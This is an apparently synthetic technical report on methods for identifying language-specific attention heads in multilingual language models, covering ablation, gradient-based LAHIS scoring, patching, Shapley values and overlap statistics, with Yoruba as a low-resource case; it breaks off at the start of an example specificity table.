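# Language-specific attention heads in multilingual language models, and the difficulty of studying Yoruba

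## Attention heads, language specialisation and low-resource languages

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that predicts text in many languages. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains parallel units called attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, has 1,024 heads.

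*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from 2019 in which researchers removed a sizeable fraction of a model's attention heads, often with little drop in performance. Researchers have since asked what the remaining heads do, and whether some of them serve particular languages. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported in *Focusing on Language* that some do. They ranked the heads of three models with a measure called Language Attention Head Importance Scores (LAHIS), then switched off the top-ranked heads for one language at a time. Performance generally fell more in that language than in the others. The study covered thirteen languages, none of them African.

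Do any attention heads specialise in one language, rather than just being useful to the model? If so, could researchers identify them for a language like Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers but little digital text, little annotated data and few benchmarks?

### From tokens to the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. This vector is called the embedding and is the starting value at the token's position.

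Each layer then adds to that value twice. The attention heads add a vector that depends on the current position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward network adds a vector that depends on the current position alone. The value at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything the heads and feed-forward networks have added so far, a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

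Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward networks often transform features and retrieve facts. If that is right, much of what a model has learned about Yoruba words may sit outside the attention heads, and a study of heads alone would miss it.

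### What one head computes

At a position *t*, an attention head multiplies the residual-stream vector by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It also multiplies the vectors at *t* and every earlier position by two more learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query with a key is the score for that pair of positions. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output at *t* is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers.

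With the queries, keys and values for all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices, the whole computation for head *i* is

$$\text{head}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_i$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would push nearly all the weight onto one position.

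Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after that division. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is therefore mostly the first position's value, with a little of the other two mixed in. The queries and keys determine how much the head takes from each position, and the values are the information it takes.

The outputs of the *h* heads in a layer then have to become a single update to the residual stream. The model lays them end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, $W_O$:

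$$\text{MultiHead} = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \ldots, \text{head}_h)\,W_O$$

The heads' contributions remain separable after multiplication by $W_O$. Each head's output is multiplied only by its own block of rows in $W_O$, so the product equals the sum $\text{head}_1 W_O^1 + \ldots + \text{head}_h W_O^h$, as Ferrando and colleagues point out. Removing one head therefore removes exactly one term from its layer's update. The indirect effects are harder to isolate, because every later layer then receives a different input.

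Because the heads' outputs are added together, experimenters can also adjust each head's contribution separately. Liu and colleagues multiply each head's output by a gate, $g_i$, before it reaches $W_O$. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes it, values in between weaken it, and values above 1 strengthen it. The method also works in models such as Llama 3, where groups of heads share keys and values to save memory, because each head still has its own queries and therefore its own output.

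### Loss, ablation, patching and circuits

Judging whether removing attention heads harmed a model requires a measure of how well the model predicts text. The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Tokenizers cut languages into pieces of different sizes, so a perplexity of 3 in one language and 12 in another does not mean that the model is better at the first. Changes within a language are safer to compare, preferably as ratios. A rise in perplexity from 3 to 4 increases the loss by 0.29 per token, as does a rise from 12 to 16, although the second rise in perplexity is four times as large.

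Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero (a gate of 0), and mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network, and zeroing a component whose output is normally far from zero gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists other choices, such as which token positions to ablate and how finely to divide the model into components, and argues that conclusions about circuits are sensitive to each of them. A description of an ablation experiment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies these choices.

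Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another, whereas ablation replaces it with zero or an average. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's internal state reflects that the sentence is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states where something is. Ablating a head does damage if the head contributes to any of these. If the experimenter instead saves the head's output on an Italian version of the prompt and inserts it into the English run, only the language differs, so any change in the answer points to a component that handles language. Inserting the output from "The Louvre is in" would instead find components that handle the landmark. Some papers count patching as a form of ablation, but this report treats the two as separate.

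Neither technique reliably isolates a head's role, because other heads can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that do little until a researcher disables the head normally responsible for a task, then take over part of its work. In one study they cite, backup heads replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. A modest effect from ablation may therefore understate what the head does in the intact model.

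Heads also work together in circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a task. The standard example has two heads, and both are needed. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model can predict C by finding the earlier B and copying what followed it. One head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about B. A second head, in a later layer, uses that information to find C. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced with activations from a different input. They note that, in practice, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. A head that matters for Hindi may be one part of a larger circuit.

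### Four meanings of "specialised for Hindi"

The sentence "this head is specialised for Hindi" can make at least four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

Removing an attention head and measuring the effect on only one language cannot show whether the head is specific to that language. For example, a hypothetical head in an early layer always attends to the preceding position and copies information about the token there. Removing it raises the loss on Hindi text from 2.00 to 2.30, and perplexity from 7.4 to 10.0, which is a large effect for one head. But removing it also raises the loss on English, Spanish and Korean by 0.31, 0.29 and 0.30, so the head is not specific to Hindi.

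| Claim | Evidence it needs | The invented head |
|---|---|---|
| It is important for Hindi text | Hindi loss rises when the head is gone | True: a rise of 0.30 |
| It is more important for Hindi than for other languages | Hindi loss rises clearly more than loss elsewhere | False: the rise is about the same in all four |
| It changes which language the model writes | Output moves into or out of Hindi when the head's output changes | False: the model writes worse Hindi, but still Hindi |
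| It computes something found only in Hindi | An account of the computation, and a search for it in other languages | False: it copies the previous token in any language |

Barez and colleagues offer a formula that separates the first two claims. They divide an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours, using absolute values. With languages in place of behaviours, the invented head scores 0.30 / 1.20, or 0.25, which is an equal share among four languages. A head whose removal had an effect of 0.30 in Hindi and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 in the others would score 0.60. The ratio should be reported with the raw effect, because a head whose removal affected Hindi by 0.003 and the other languages not at all would score a perfect 1.0 despite having almost no effect. The score also depends on the comparison languages, so a head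 that matters equally for Hindi and Urdu will look specific to Hindi in any study that leaves out Urdu.

The effect of removing a head can also be a poor guide to whether the head is specific to a language. Some heads might join up word fragments produced by the tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits Hindi words more finely than English ones, removing such a head could harm performance in Hindi more, even though the head does the same job in both languages. Results for Yoruba will raise the same suspicion, because tokenizers often break its accented spelling into many pieces. Conversely, removing a head that makes the model more likely to answer in Hindi might barely change its perplexity on a Hindi article, because the earlier words already show which language the article is in.

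The claim about computation is the hardest to establish, and it is probably too strong for most languages. Hindi, for example, shares almost all of its grammar with Urdu. A careful researcher would usually make only the weaker claim, "found in Hindi and few of the other languages tested".

Published work does not always keep these meanings apart. The LAHIS score estimates how much a head contributes to one language, but Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim when describing the method, writing that high-scoring heads "can be regarded as language-specific heads". Their experiments apply a stricter standard by excluding heads that score highly in every language and checking how each removal affects the other languages. Under this stricter usage, which is worth keeping, a language-specific head is one whose removal harms one language clearly more than others, and a language-general head is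 one that scores as important in every language tested. Neither label implies anything about the language of the output or about a computation unique to one language.

### Low-resource languages and Yoruba

A low-resource language has little usable digital text, annotation and test material, however many people speak it. Each shortage affects a different part of the study of attention heads. Researchers need running text to score heads, and annotation, such as labels for parts of speech or names, to find out what a head does. To show that removing heads damaged more than next-token prediction, they need a test on which the intact model does reasonably well.

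The most common classification comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues, used Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text, and sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes:

- 0, the Left-Behinds: almost no data of either kind
- 1, the Scraping-Bys: some text, almost no labelled data
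- 2, the Hopefuls: a small set of labelled datasets
- 3, the Rising Stars: a strong web presence, but too little labelled data
- 4, the Underdogs: a great deal of text, less labelled data than the top class
- 5, the Winners: plenty of both

Class 0 contains 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, and class 5 contains seven. The number of speakers does not determine how many resources a language has. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages with about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The first had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the catalogues, while the second had 5,500 articles and two entries.

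The scheme has weaknesses. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) warns that the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists, and that counts from web crawls are better if the software has identified the language correctly. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 734 papers, reports the broader objection that being low-resource also involves social and political conditions and resources other than data. The classes remain a reasonable first guide for choosing text and tests, but they date from 2020 and do not measure quality.

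Yoruba is a Niger-Congo language of south-western Nigeria, Benin and Togo, with smaller communities elsewhere. Estimates range from 46 million speakers (*AfroBench*, 2023) to about 50 million (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá*, 2025). The alphabet used in Nigeria has 25 letters. It omits c, q, v, x and z from the Latin alphabet and adds ẹ, ọ, ṣ and gb. The language has three tones. Writers mark the high tone with an acute accent and the low tone with a grave accent, and usually leave the middle tone unmarked. Tone marks and underdots are part of the spelling and distinguish words that would otherwise look the same.

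*The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021) notes that Yoruba is a Hopeful in the 2020 classification. That is a fairly good position by African standards, since only Afrikaans ranked higher, in class 3. But the models in which researchers look for language-specific heads may still handle Yoruba poorly. Alabi and colleagues found no African language on the official support lists of Llama 3 or Gemma 2, two widely used families of open models. A model may have learned some Yoruba from its training text, but researchers have to measure how much before removing any heads.

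## Scoring how much each head matters for a language

An importance score estimates how much a model's loss on a text would rise without a given attention head. Researchers score every head in each language under study, then use the rankings to decide which heads to examine. The fastest scoring methods take seconds, while the most demanding are impossible to compute exactly for a large model, so researchers often choose a method based on how much compute it needs.

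### Removing one head at a time

The most direct method is to switch a head off and measure the loss again. For a head $h_i$ and a collection of texts $\mathcal{X}_c$ in language *c*, Liu and colleagues write the score as

$$\text{ImpScore}_c(h_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\mathcal{L}(h_i = 0 \mid x) - \mathcal{L}(x)\right] \tag{5}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the texts and the equation number follows their paper. If the average Hindi loss is 2.00 with the head and 2.03 without it, the head scores 0.03 for Hindi.

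A negative score means the model predicts the language better without the head. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed 96 heads, one at a time, from one part of an English-to-French translation model. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it.

Every head needs its own run over the texts. Aya-23-8B needs 1,024 runs per language plus one with the model intact, or more than 10,000 runs for the ten languages in which Liu and colleagues scored it. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, tried the exact method on a compressed version of the same model. With each head turned off in turn, the model answered the same 500 questions in English and in Hindi. Naufil tested the 384 heads in the last 12 layers, which took 384,000 answers, and then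 stopped to finish the project early. The 640 untested heads include those in the lower layers, where Liu and colleagues found most of their high-scoring heads.

Naufil also measured accuracy, which is coarser than loss. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, so each answer counted for 0.2 percentage points, and a head's small effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. Loss can reflect a slight change in the probability of every token.

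Exact ablation measures only the effect of removing one head, in one particular way, with all the others in place. The score can understate a head's importance if backup heads compensate for its removal. It also depends on the texts. When Michel and colleagues repeated their removals on a second test set from a different domain, the effects on the two sets correlated at above 0.5, which is far from perfect agreement. Single removals are also not always the best guide to removing many heads together. When the same study pruned heads in order of importance, the order from a gradient score, which takes less compute, preserved performance better than the order from exact ablation.

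### The gradient shortcut

The gradient score replaces the separate runs with an approximation. Suppose an experimenter turns the gate *m* on a head's output down from 1 to 0. The derivative $d\mathcal{L}/dm$ at *m* = 1 is the slope of the loss at the start of that path. A first-order Taylor expansion assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) \approx \mathcal{L}(1) + (0 - 1)\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) \approx -\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm}$$

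A gradient of −0.04 therefore predicts that removing the head will raise the loss by 0.04, and a gradient of +0.04 predicts an equal decrease.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivative for every gate in a single backward pass. The cost no longer depends on the number of heads. By the chain rule, each derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_h} = \sum_t \text{head}_h(t) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{head}_h(t)}$$

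where the sum runs over token positions. The first factor is the vector the head produces, and the second is how the loss responds to a small change in that vector. A head with a large output still gets a gradient near zero if the output points in a direction that makes no difference to the prediction.

Michel and colleagues introduced this score for attention heads in 2019, adapting a method that Molchanov and colleagues had used to prune image-recognition networks. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied it to next-token prediction in a 66-billion-parameter language model. According to *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), it remains a widely used criterion for pruning heads.

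Gradient scoring is much faster than exact intervention. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared the two for a related method, which intervenes on a head's weights instead of its output. The exact version took hundreds to thousands of seconds to score the heads, while the gradient version took only a few seconds. Their lists of the top 20 heads overlapped substantially but not completely, so the paper recommends screening heads with the gradient version and confirming the results with exact intervention.

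Michel and colleagues averaged the absolute value of the gradient over texts. They found taking the absolute value crucial, because otherwise the contributions of a head that helped a lot on some texts and harmed the model on others would cancel out. But the absolute value also discards the sign, and Held and Yang (2023) object in *Shapley Head Pruning* that such a score rises for both harmful and beneficial heads.

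### The LAHIS formula

LAHIS keeps the absolute value and adds a test of the sign. Liu and colleagues first estimate the size of the effect of removing head *i*:

$$\Delta\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\left|m_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_i}\right|\right] \tag{6}$$

The factor $m_i$ allows for gates that start at a value other than 1, since the path to zero is then longer or shorter. With the gate at 1 it has no effect. They next compute the share of texts on which the gradient is negative, meaning that removal should hurt:

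$$W_{\text{neg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\mathbb{I}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_i} < 0\right)\right] \tag{7}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final score is

$$\text{LAHIS}_c(h_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\left|m_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_i}\right| \cdot \mathbb{I}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_i} < 0\right)\right] \tag{8}$$

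The paper's description of the final score does not match its last formula. It describes the score as the estimated loss difference weighted by $W_{\text{neg}}$, which would be the product of two averages, (6) × (7). Equation 8 instead puts the indicator inside a single average, so each text with a positive gradient counts as zero. An invented example with four chunks of text and all gates at 1 shows when this matters.

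| Head | Gradients on the four chunks | Average predicted change in loss on removal | Equation 8 | Product of (6) and (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04, −0.05, −0.03, −0.04 | +0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| B | −0.12, +0.12, −0.10, +0.10 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| C | −0.02, −0.02, −0.02, +0.20 | −0.035 | 0.015 | 0.049 |

The two versions agree for heads A and B but not for head C, which helps slightly on three chunks and does a lot of harm on the fourth. To first order, removing C would improve the model. Equation 8 ranks C last, while the product ranks it above A, which helps on every chunk. Anyone reusing LAHIS should check which version the released code computes.

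The code should also show what counts as one *x*. The paper describes the method as a single forward and backward pass over a corpus, which leaves unclear whether the average is over single samples or batches. If that description is literal, one backward pass on the loss of the whole corpus would give one gradient per head, and $W_{\text{neg}}$ could only be 0 or 1. The paper also describes the gates as trainable and mentions tracking their updates during training. If the code adjusts the gates between batches, the later gradients are computed on a slightly altered model.

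In the older method, Michel and colleagues divided the scores in each layer by their $\ell_2$ norm before comparing heads across the model. These equations omit that step, which gives every layer the same overall weight and tends to spread the top-ranked heads over more layers. The omission may partly explain why LAHIS heads are concentrated in the lower layers.

### Why noisy text raises the scores

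Head B in the table has a higher LAHIS score than head A under either version, yet its gradients sum to zero, so to first order, removing it would not change the average loss. B scores higher because the formula keeps the chunks on which B seems to help and sets the others to zero, so fluctuations in opposite directions do not cancel.

This bias affects every head whose gradient varies from chunk to chunk. If a head's gradients are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of equation 8 is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. Scanning errors, stray passages in another language and inconsistent spelling probably make gradients more variable, which would raise the scores even of heads that contribute nothing on average. A head could therefore score higher in Yoruba than in English because the Yoruba corpus is messier.

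Larger batches reduce the problem because gradients of opposite sign cancel before the formula discards the positive ones. If the experimenter joins the first two chunks into one batch and the last two into another, head A's gradients become −0.045 and −0.035, and its score is still 0.04. Head B's gradients both become 0, and its score falls to zero. The cancellation depends on which chunks are batched together. If the first chunk were joined with the third and the second with the fourth, head B's gradients would be −0.11 and +0.11, and its score would stay at 0.055. With independent chunks, the inflation shrinks on average with the square root of the batch size, so batches of 16 reduce it to a quarter. If memory is short, averaging the gradients of several small batches before testing the sign has the same effect.

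Collecting more text at the same batch size makes the estimate more precise but leaves it just as inflated. Comparisons between languages should therefore use the same number of tokens per batch in each language, as well as corpora of the same size.

The simplest safeguard is to record the signed average of $-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial m$, with its standard error, next to the LAHIS score. The same backward passes supply both. If a head has a high LAHIS score but a signed average near zero, as B does, the score is suspect, though not always an artefact. A head might help with news text and hurt with dialogue, and the absolute value would capture effects that cancel out in the signed average. Even then, the high score would not be evidence that removing the head harms the model's overall performance in the language.

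### Where the linear approximation fails

Even with clean text and large batches, assuming a constant slope introduces error, because the loss rarely changes in a straight line over a step as large as moving a gate from 1 to 0.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the correct one leads by 5 points before the softmax, giving it a probability of 0.993. If one head supplies 4 of those points, removing it cuts the lead to 1 and the probability to 0.731, which raises the loss by 0.31. The gradient estimate of this rise is only 0.027, less than a tenth of the true figure, because the model was already almost certain and weakening the head slightly barely changes the probability. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the general result that the main term in the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct token.

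The size of the error therefore depends on how well the model predicts text in the language. Suppose the same head supplies the same 4 points in a language where the correct token leads by only 1 point with the head in place. Removing the head raises the loss by 2.74, while the gradient estimate is 1.08, which is too low by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 11. Someone comparing gradient scores between English and Yoruba could mistake this difference in the estimate's accuracy for a difference in what the head does.

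Attention in later layers can also hide an effect. If a later head's softmax is saturated, with nearly all its weight on other positions, a small change in the input hardly moves the weight on a given position, but a large one might. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that a weight of $\alpha$ becomes large only after its attention score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. *AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention as a cause of false negatives in gradient estimates, where a component matters but scores near zero. This cause may not be common. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching a whole internal state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were held fixed, so most of the effect did not pass through changes in attention.

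Most of the research on these errors is about attribution patching, which applies the same shortcut to activation patching. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's output on two inputs. If the replacement output is zero, this gives exactly $-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial m$, so LAHIS has the same weaknesses. The published error rates may not apply to LAHIS, because they come mainly from swapping words or names in short prompts.

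Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into a second-order term and a smaller remainder. For a gate, the better estimate is

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) \approx -\mathcal{L}'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}''(1)$$

where $\mathcal{L}''$ is the curvature, or the rate at which the slope changes. They found that most of the curvature arises in the layers after the component. Measured across the whole network, it was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction that looks only at the component therefore does not work.

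They also propose a reliability score, which is the magnitude of the second-order term divided by that of the first-order estimate. A score far below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score around 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The two-token example above, in the language the model knows well, scores about 2. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted loss increase from 0.027 to 0.080, still only a quarter of the true 0.31. For such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several short steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Each correction takes about three times as long as a backward pass, so they apply it only to components with high scores.

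Averaging over more text does not remove this kind of error either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the same components tend to have errors in the same direction across prompts. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Because the errors are regular, they could correct the estimates for attention heads in two Qwen models. They measured the exact effects on some prompts, calculated each head's typical error and added it to the estimates for new prompts. This reduced the error in the average effects by 75–79% on a fact-completion task. The correction might work less well for a language corpus, because running text is more varied than prompts for a single task.

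A study of Aya-23-8B could use the same idea without the full procedure by running exact ablation on the 50 heads with the highest gradient scores and on 50 chosen at random from the rest. That takes 100 runs per language instead of 1,024. The first group would show whether the high-scoring heads really matter, and the second would show roughly how often the gradient misses an important head. *AtP* proposes a similar check, which patches random subsets of the low-scoring components to put a statistical bound on what the screening missed.

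### Scores from patching

Some studies score heads by activation patching instead of removal. The usual summary is the average indirect effect, which Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, used to choose heads for a safety intervention in twelve languages. Each of their prompts contains several solved examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, followed by an unsolved one. The procedure has three steps:

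1. Run the model on the correct prompts for a task and record the head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and record the probability of the correct final answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the recorded average, and measure how much the probability recovers.

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's causal indirect effect on that prompt is 0.15. The average indirect effect is the mean of this effect over all prompts and tasks. The method requires a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt, so it takes at least as much computation as exact ablation on the same number of texts.

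Patching also measures something different, because the correct and shuffled prompts are in the same language and the patch mainly restores information about the task. A head that scores highly in Bengali may carry the instruction "give the capital" in every language. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the procedure in each language with translations of five tasks (classifying news, classifying the sentiment of reviews, and supplying antonyms, capitals and currencies). Only a comparison of those results across languages could show that a head matters more in one of them. The method also requires a model that can do the tasks. If the model cannot name capitals in Yoruba even from correct examples, the recorded outputs contain little that could restore the answer, and every head will score near zero.

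### Shapley values

Shapley values address the problem of heads that cover for each other. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members according to what each adds. Held and Yang applied it to the attention heads of XLM-R, an older multilingual model, in 2023. The players are the heads, and the earnings $V(A)$ are the model's accuracy with only the set of heads *A* switched on, minus its accuracy with none. A head's value is its average contribution over many different sets of other heads:

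$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{A \in P}\left[V(A \cup h) - V(A)\right]$$

Here *P* is the collection of sets that arise from switching the heads on in every possible order.

Suppose two heads do the same job. Either one alone raises accuracy by 30 points, and having both adds nothing more. Removing just one from the full model has no effect, so exact ablation gives both a score of zero. Shapley values instead average how much each head adds over every order in which the heads can be added. The first head adds 30 points and the second adds none, so each scores 15 on average.

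Computing the values exactly takes $2^N$ evaluations for *N* heads, or about $10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of XLM-R. Held and Yang therefore sampled random orders in which to remove the heads. They abandoned each order once fewer than half the heads remained, and stopped sampling a head once they were confident that its value was above or below zero. Even if it stopped halfway, one random order for Aya-23-8B would take around 512 evaluations, and a stable estimate needs many orders.

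Unlike gradients, Shapley values work directly with accuracy, which has no useful gradient, and they are positive for helpful heads and negative for harmful ones. The sign made a practical difference in some languages. Held and Yang removed the four lowest-ranked heads for Greek from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.3% when they ranked heads by Shapley value, but fell to 72.8% when they used Michel and colleagues' gradient ranking. The disadvantage, apart from the extra computation, is that many of the sampled sets leave out a large number of heads, so a head's score partly reflects its effect in damaged models that nobody uses.

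*Causal Head Gating* (2025) offers an easier way to get signed scores. Its method learns a gate for each head by training on next-token prediction, and sorts heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant. In four Llama 3 models, removing the heads with the highest facilitating scores made the correct answers less probable, removing interfering heads made them more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. The method needs only running text, so it could be applied to a language that has no annotated data.

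### Scores from attention weights

The scores that require the least computation use the attention weights, which a forward pass already produces. For example, a researcher might rank heads by how much attention they give to words in a particular language. Such a score leaves out the value vectors and the output matrix, so a head can attend heavily to a word and contribute almost nothing. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* makes the related criticism that attention-based scores for heads that retrieve information from earlier text do not depend on which token is the correct answer.

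In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied translations in which one word depends on an earlier sentence, such as choosing the gender of a pronoun. They found that a head's average attention to the relevant word did not necessarily relate to the model's performance. They instead used the gradient of a loss with respect to the attention weights to predict which heads would improve accuracy if they attended more to that word.

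The choice of loss greatly affected how well the gradients ranked heads. Maka and colleagues rated each loss by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the heads that really improve accuracy come at the top of the ranking. The ordinary loss on the correct word, the same kind that LAHIS uses, scored below 0.04 in six of seven tests. A loss that compared the probabilities of the correct and incorrect words scored between 0.45 and 0.68. These results are a good reason not to assume that heads ranked by their effect on Wikipedia text will be the ones that matter for translation or question answering, though they don't test LAHIS directly, since it predicts the effect of removing a head on the loss itself. Even with their best gradients, Maka and colleagues also tested the top-ranked heads by changing the attention directly, which took more than 96% less computation than testing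 every head this way.

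## Selecting heads from the scores and testing them by ablation

Importance scores only rank heads. To claim that some heads are specific to Hindi, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, remove the heads that score above it, and check whether this harms performance in Hindi more than in other languages, and more than removing other heads does.

### Where to draw the line

Liu and colleagues take the top 2% of heads for each language, about 20 of the 1,024 in Aya-23-8B, and exclude the general ones. They count a head as general if it ranks in the top 4% for every language tested on Aya-23-8B, or in the top 19% for every language tested on Llama-3.2-3B. About 1% of heads are general in Aya-23-8B and 5% in Llama-3.2-3B. They give no rule for setting the threshold on another model. It is also unclear whether they take the 2% before or after excluding the general heads. Aya-23-8B has about ten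 general heads, so its Hindi list could have from 10 to 20 heads.

Small changes to the threshold can change a head's label from "specific" to "general". Suppose a head in Aya-23-8B ranks 15th for Hindi, 45th for Korean, and in the top 41 for the other eight languages. A 4% threshold selects the top 41 heads for each language, so this head misses the cutoff for Korean and stays on the Hindi list instead of joining the general group. A 5% threshold selects 51 heads, which makes it general. Even at 4%, it would have been general if the study had left out Korean.

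Banerjee and colleagues use a looser rule for the universal version of their safety method, selecting any head that ranks near the top for at least 75% of the languages (nine of their twelve). The head in the example would easily meet this threshold. Under the stricter rule, a head that matters in nine languages out of ten can appear on nine "language-specific" lists. Reporting how many languages each head ranks highly in would avoid forcing such heads into one category or the other.

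The choice of languages also affects which heads seem to do nothing. Naufil compared only English and Hindi, and notes that heads with no effect in either might matter for another language, such as Japanese. Liu and colleagues tested ten languages on Aya-23-8B, a different set of ten on Llama-3.2-3B and seven on Mistral-7B, so "general" means something slightly different for each model.

Repeating the ablation at several cut-offs shows how much the result depends on the number of heads removed. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 32 and 50 heads in a ranking, and so on until none remain, and compares the results with five random orderings. If removing the top 13, 20 or 32 Hindi heads harms Hindi most each time, the conclusion does not depend on having chosen 20.

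### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose the Hindi and Korean lists have three heads in common. Two random lists of *k* heads from a model with *N* heads share $k^2/N$ on average, which for lists of 20 is

$$\frac{20^2}{1024} \approx 0.39$$

About 67% of such pairs share no heads, 27% share one, and 0.6% share three or more. Three shared heads would therefore be unusual for one pair of languages, but ten languages make 45 pairs, and the probability that at least one pair shares three or more is about 23%. Long lists overlap much more, and two random halves of the model would share 256 heads on average.

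This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to appear on a list, but LAHIS mostly picks heads in the lower layers. If both lists came entirely from the 256 heads in the lowest eight of the 32 layers, the expected overlap would rise to 1.6. A better baseline is to shuffle the scores within each layer many times and count the overlap each time.

Liu and colleagues found about ten general heads in Aya-23-8B, meaning heads that rank in the top 4% for all ten languages. If the ten lists were independent, the expected number would be $1024 \times 0.04^{10}$, or about $10^{-11}$, so chance cannot explain the result. The overlap could arise because these heads process language in general or because they have large gradients on any text.

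The choice of scoring method can affect which components are selected more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, from five models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The index was only 0.23 when two scoring methods were applied to the same task, compared with 0.56 when one method was applied to two different tasks. Two lists of 20 heads with an index of 0.23 would share seven or eight heads. Similar disagreement between scoring methods could easily hide a difference between Hindi and Korean, so a study should use the same method for every language and, ideally, repeat the comparison with a second method.

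### Reading a specificity matrix

The researcher tests the lists by removing the heads on each one in turn and measuring the effect on every language. The results form a specificity matrix, with a row for each set of removed heads and a column for each language. In the invented example below, each cell gives the rise in loss per token, with the rise in perplexity in brackets.

| Heads removed | Hindi (perplexity 3.0 when intact) | Portuguese (12.0) | Korean (7.0) |
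|---|---|---|---|
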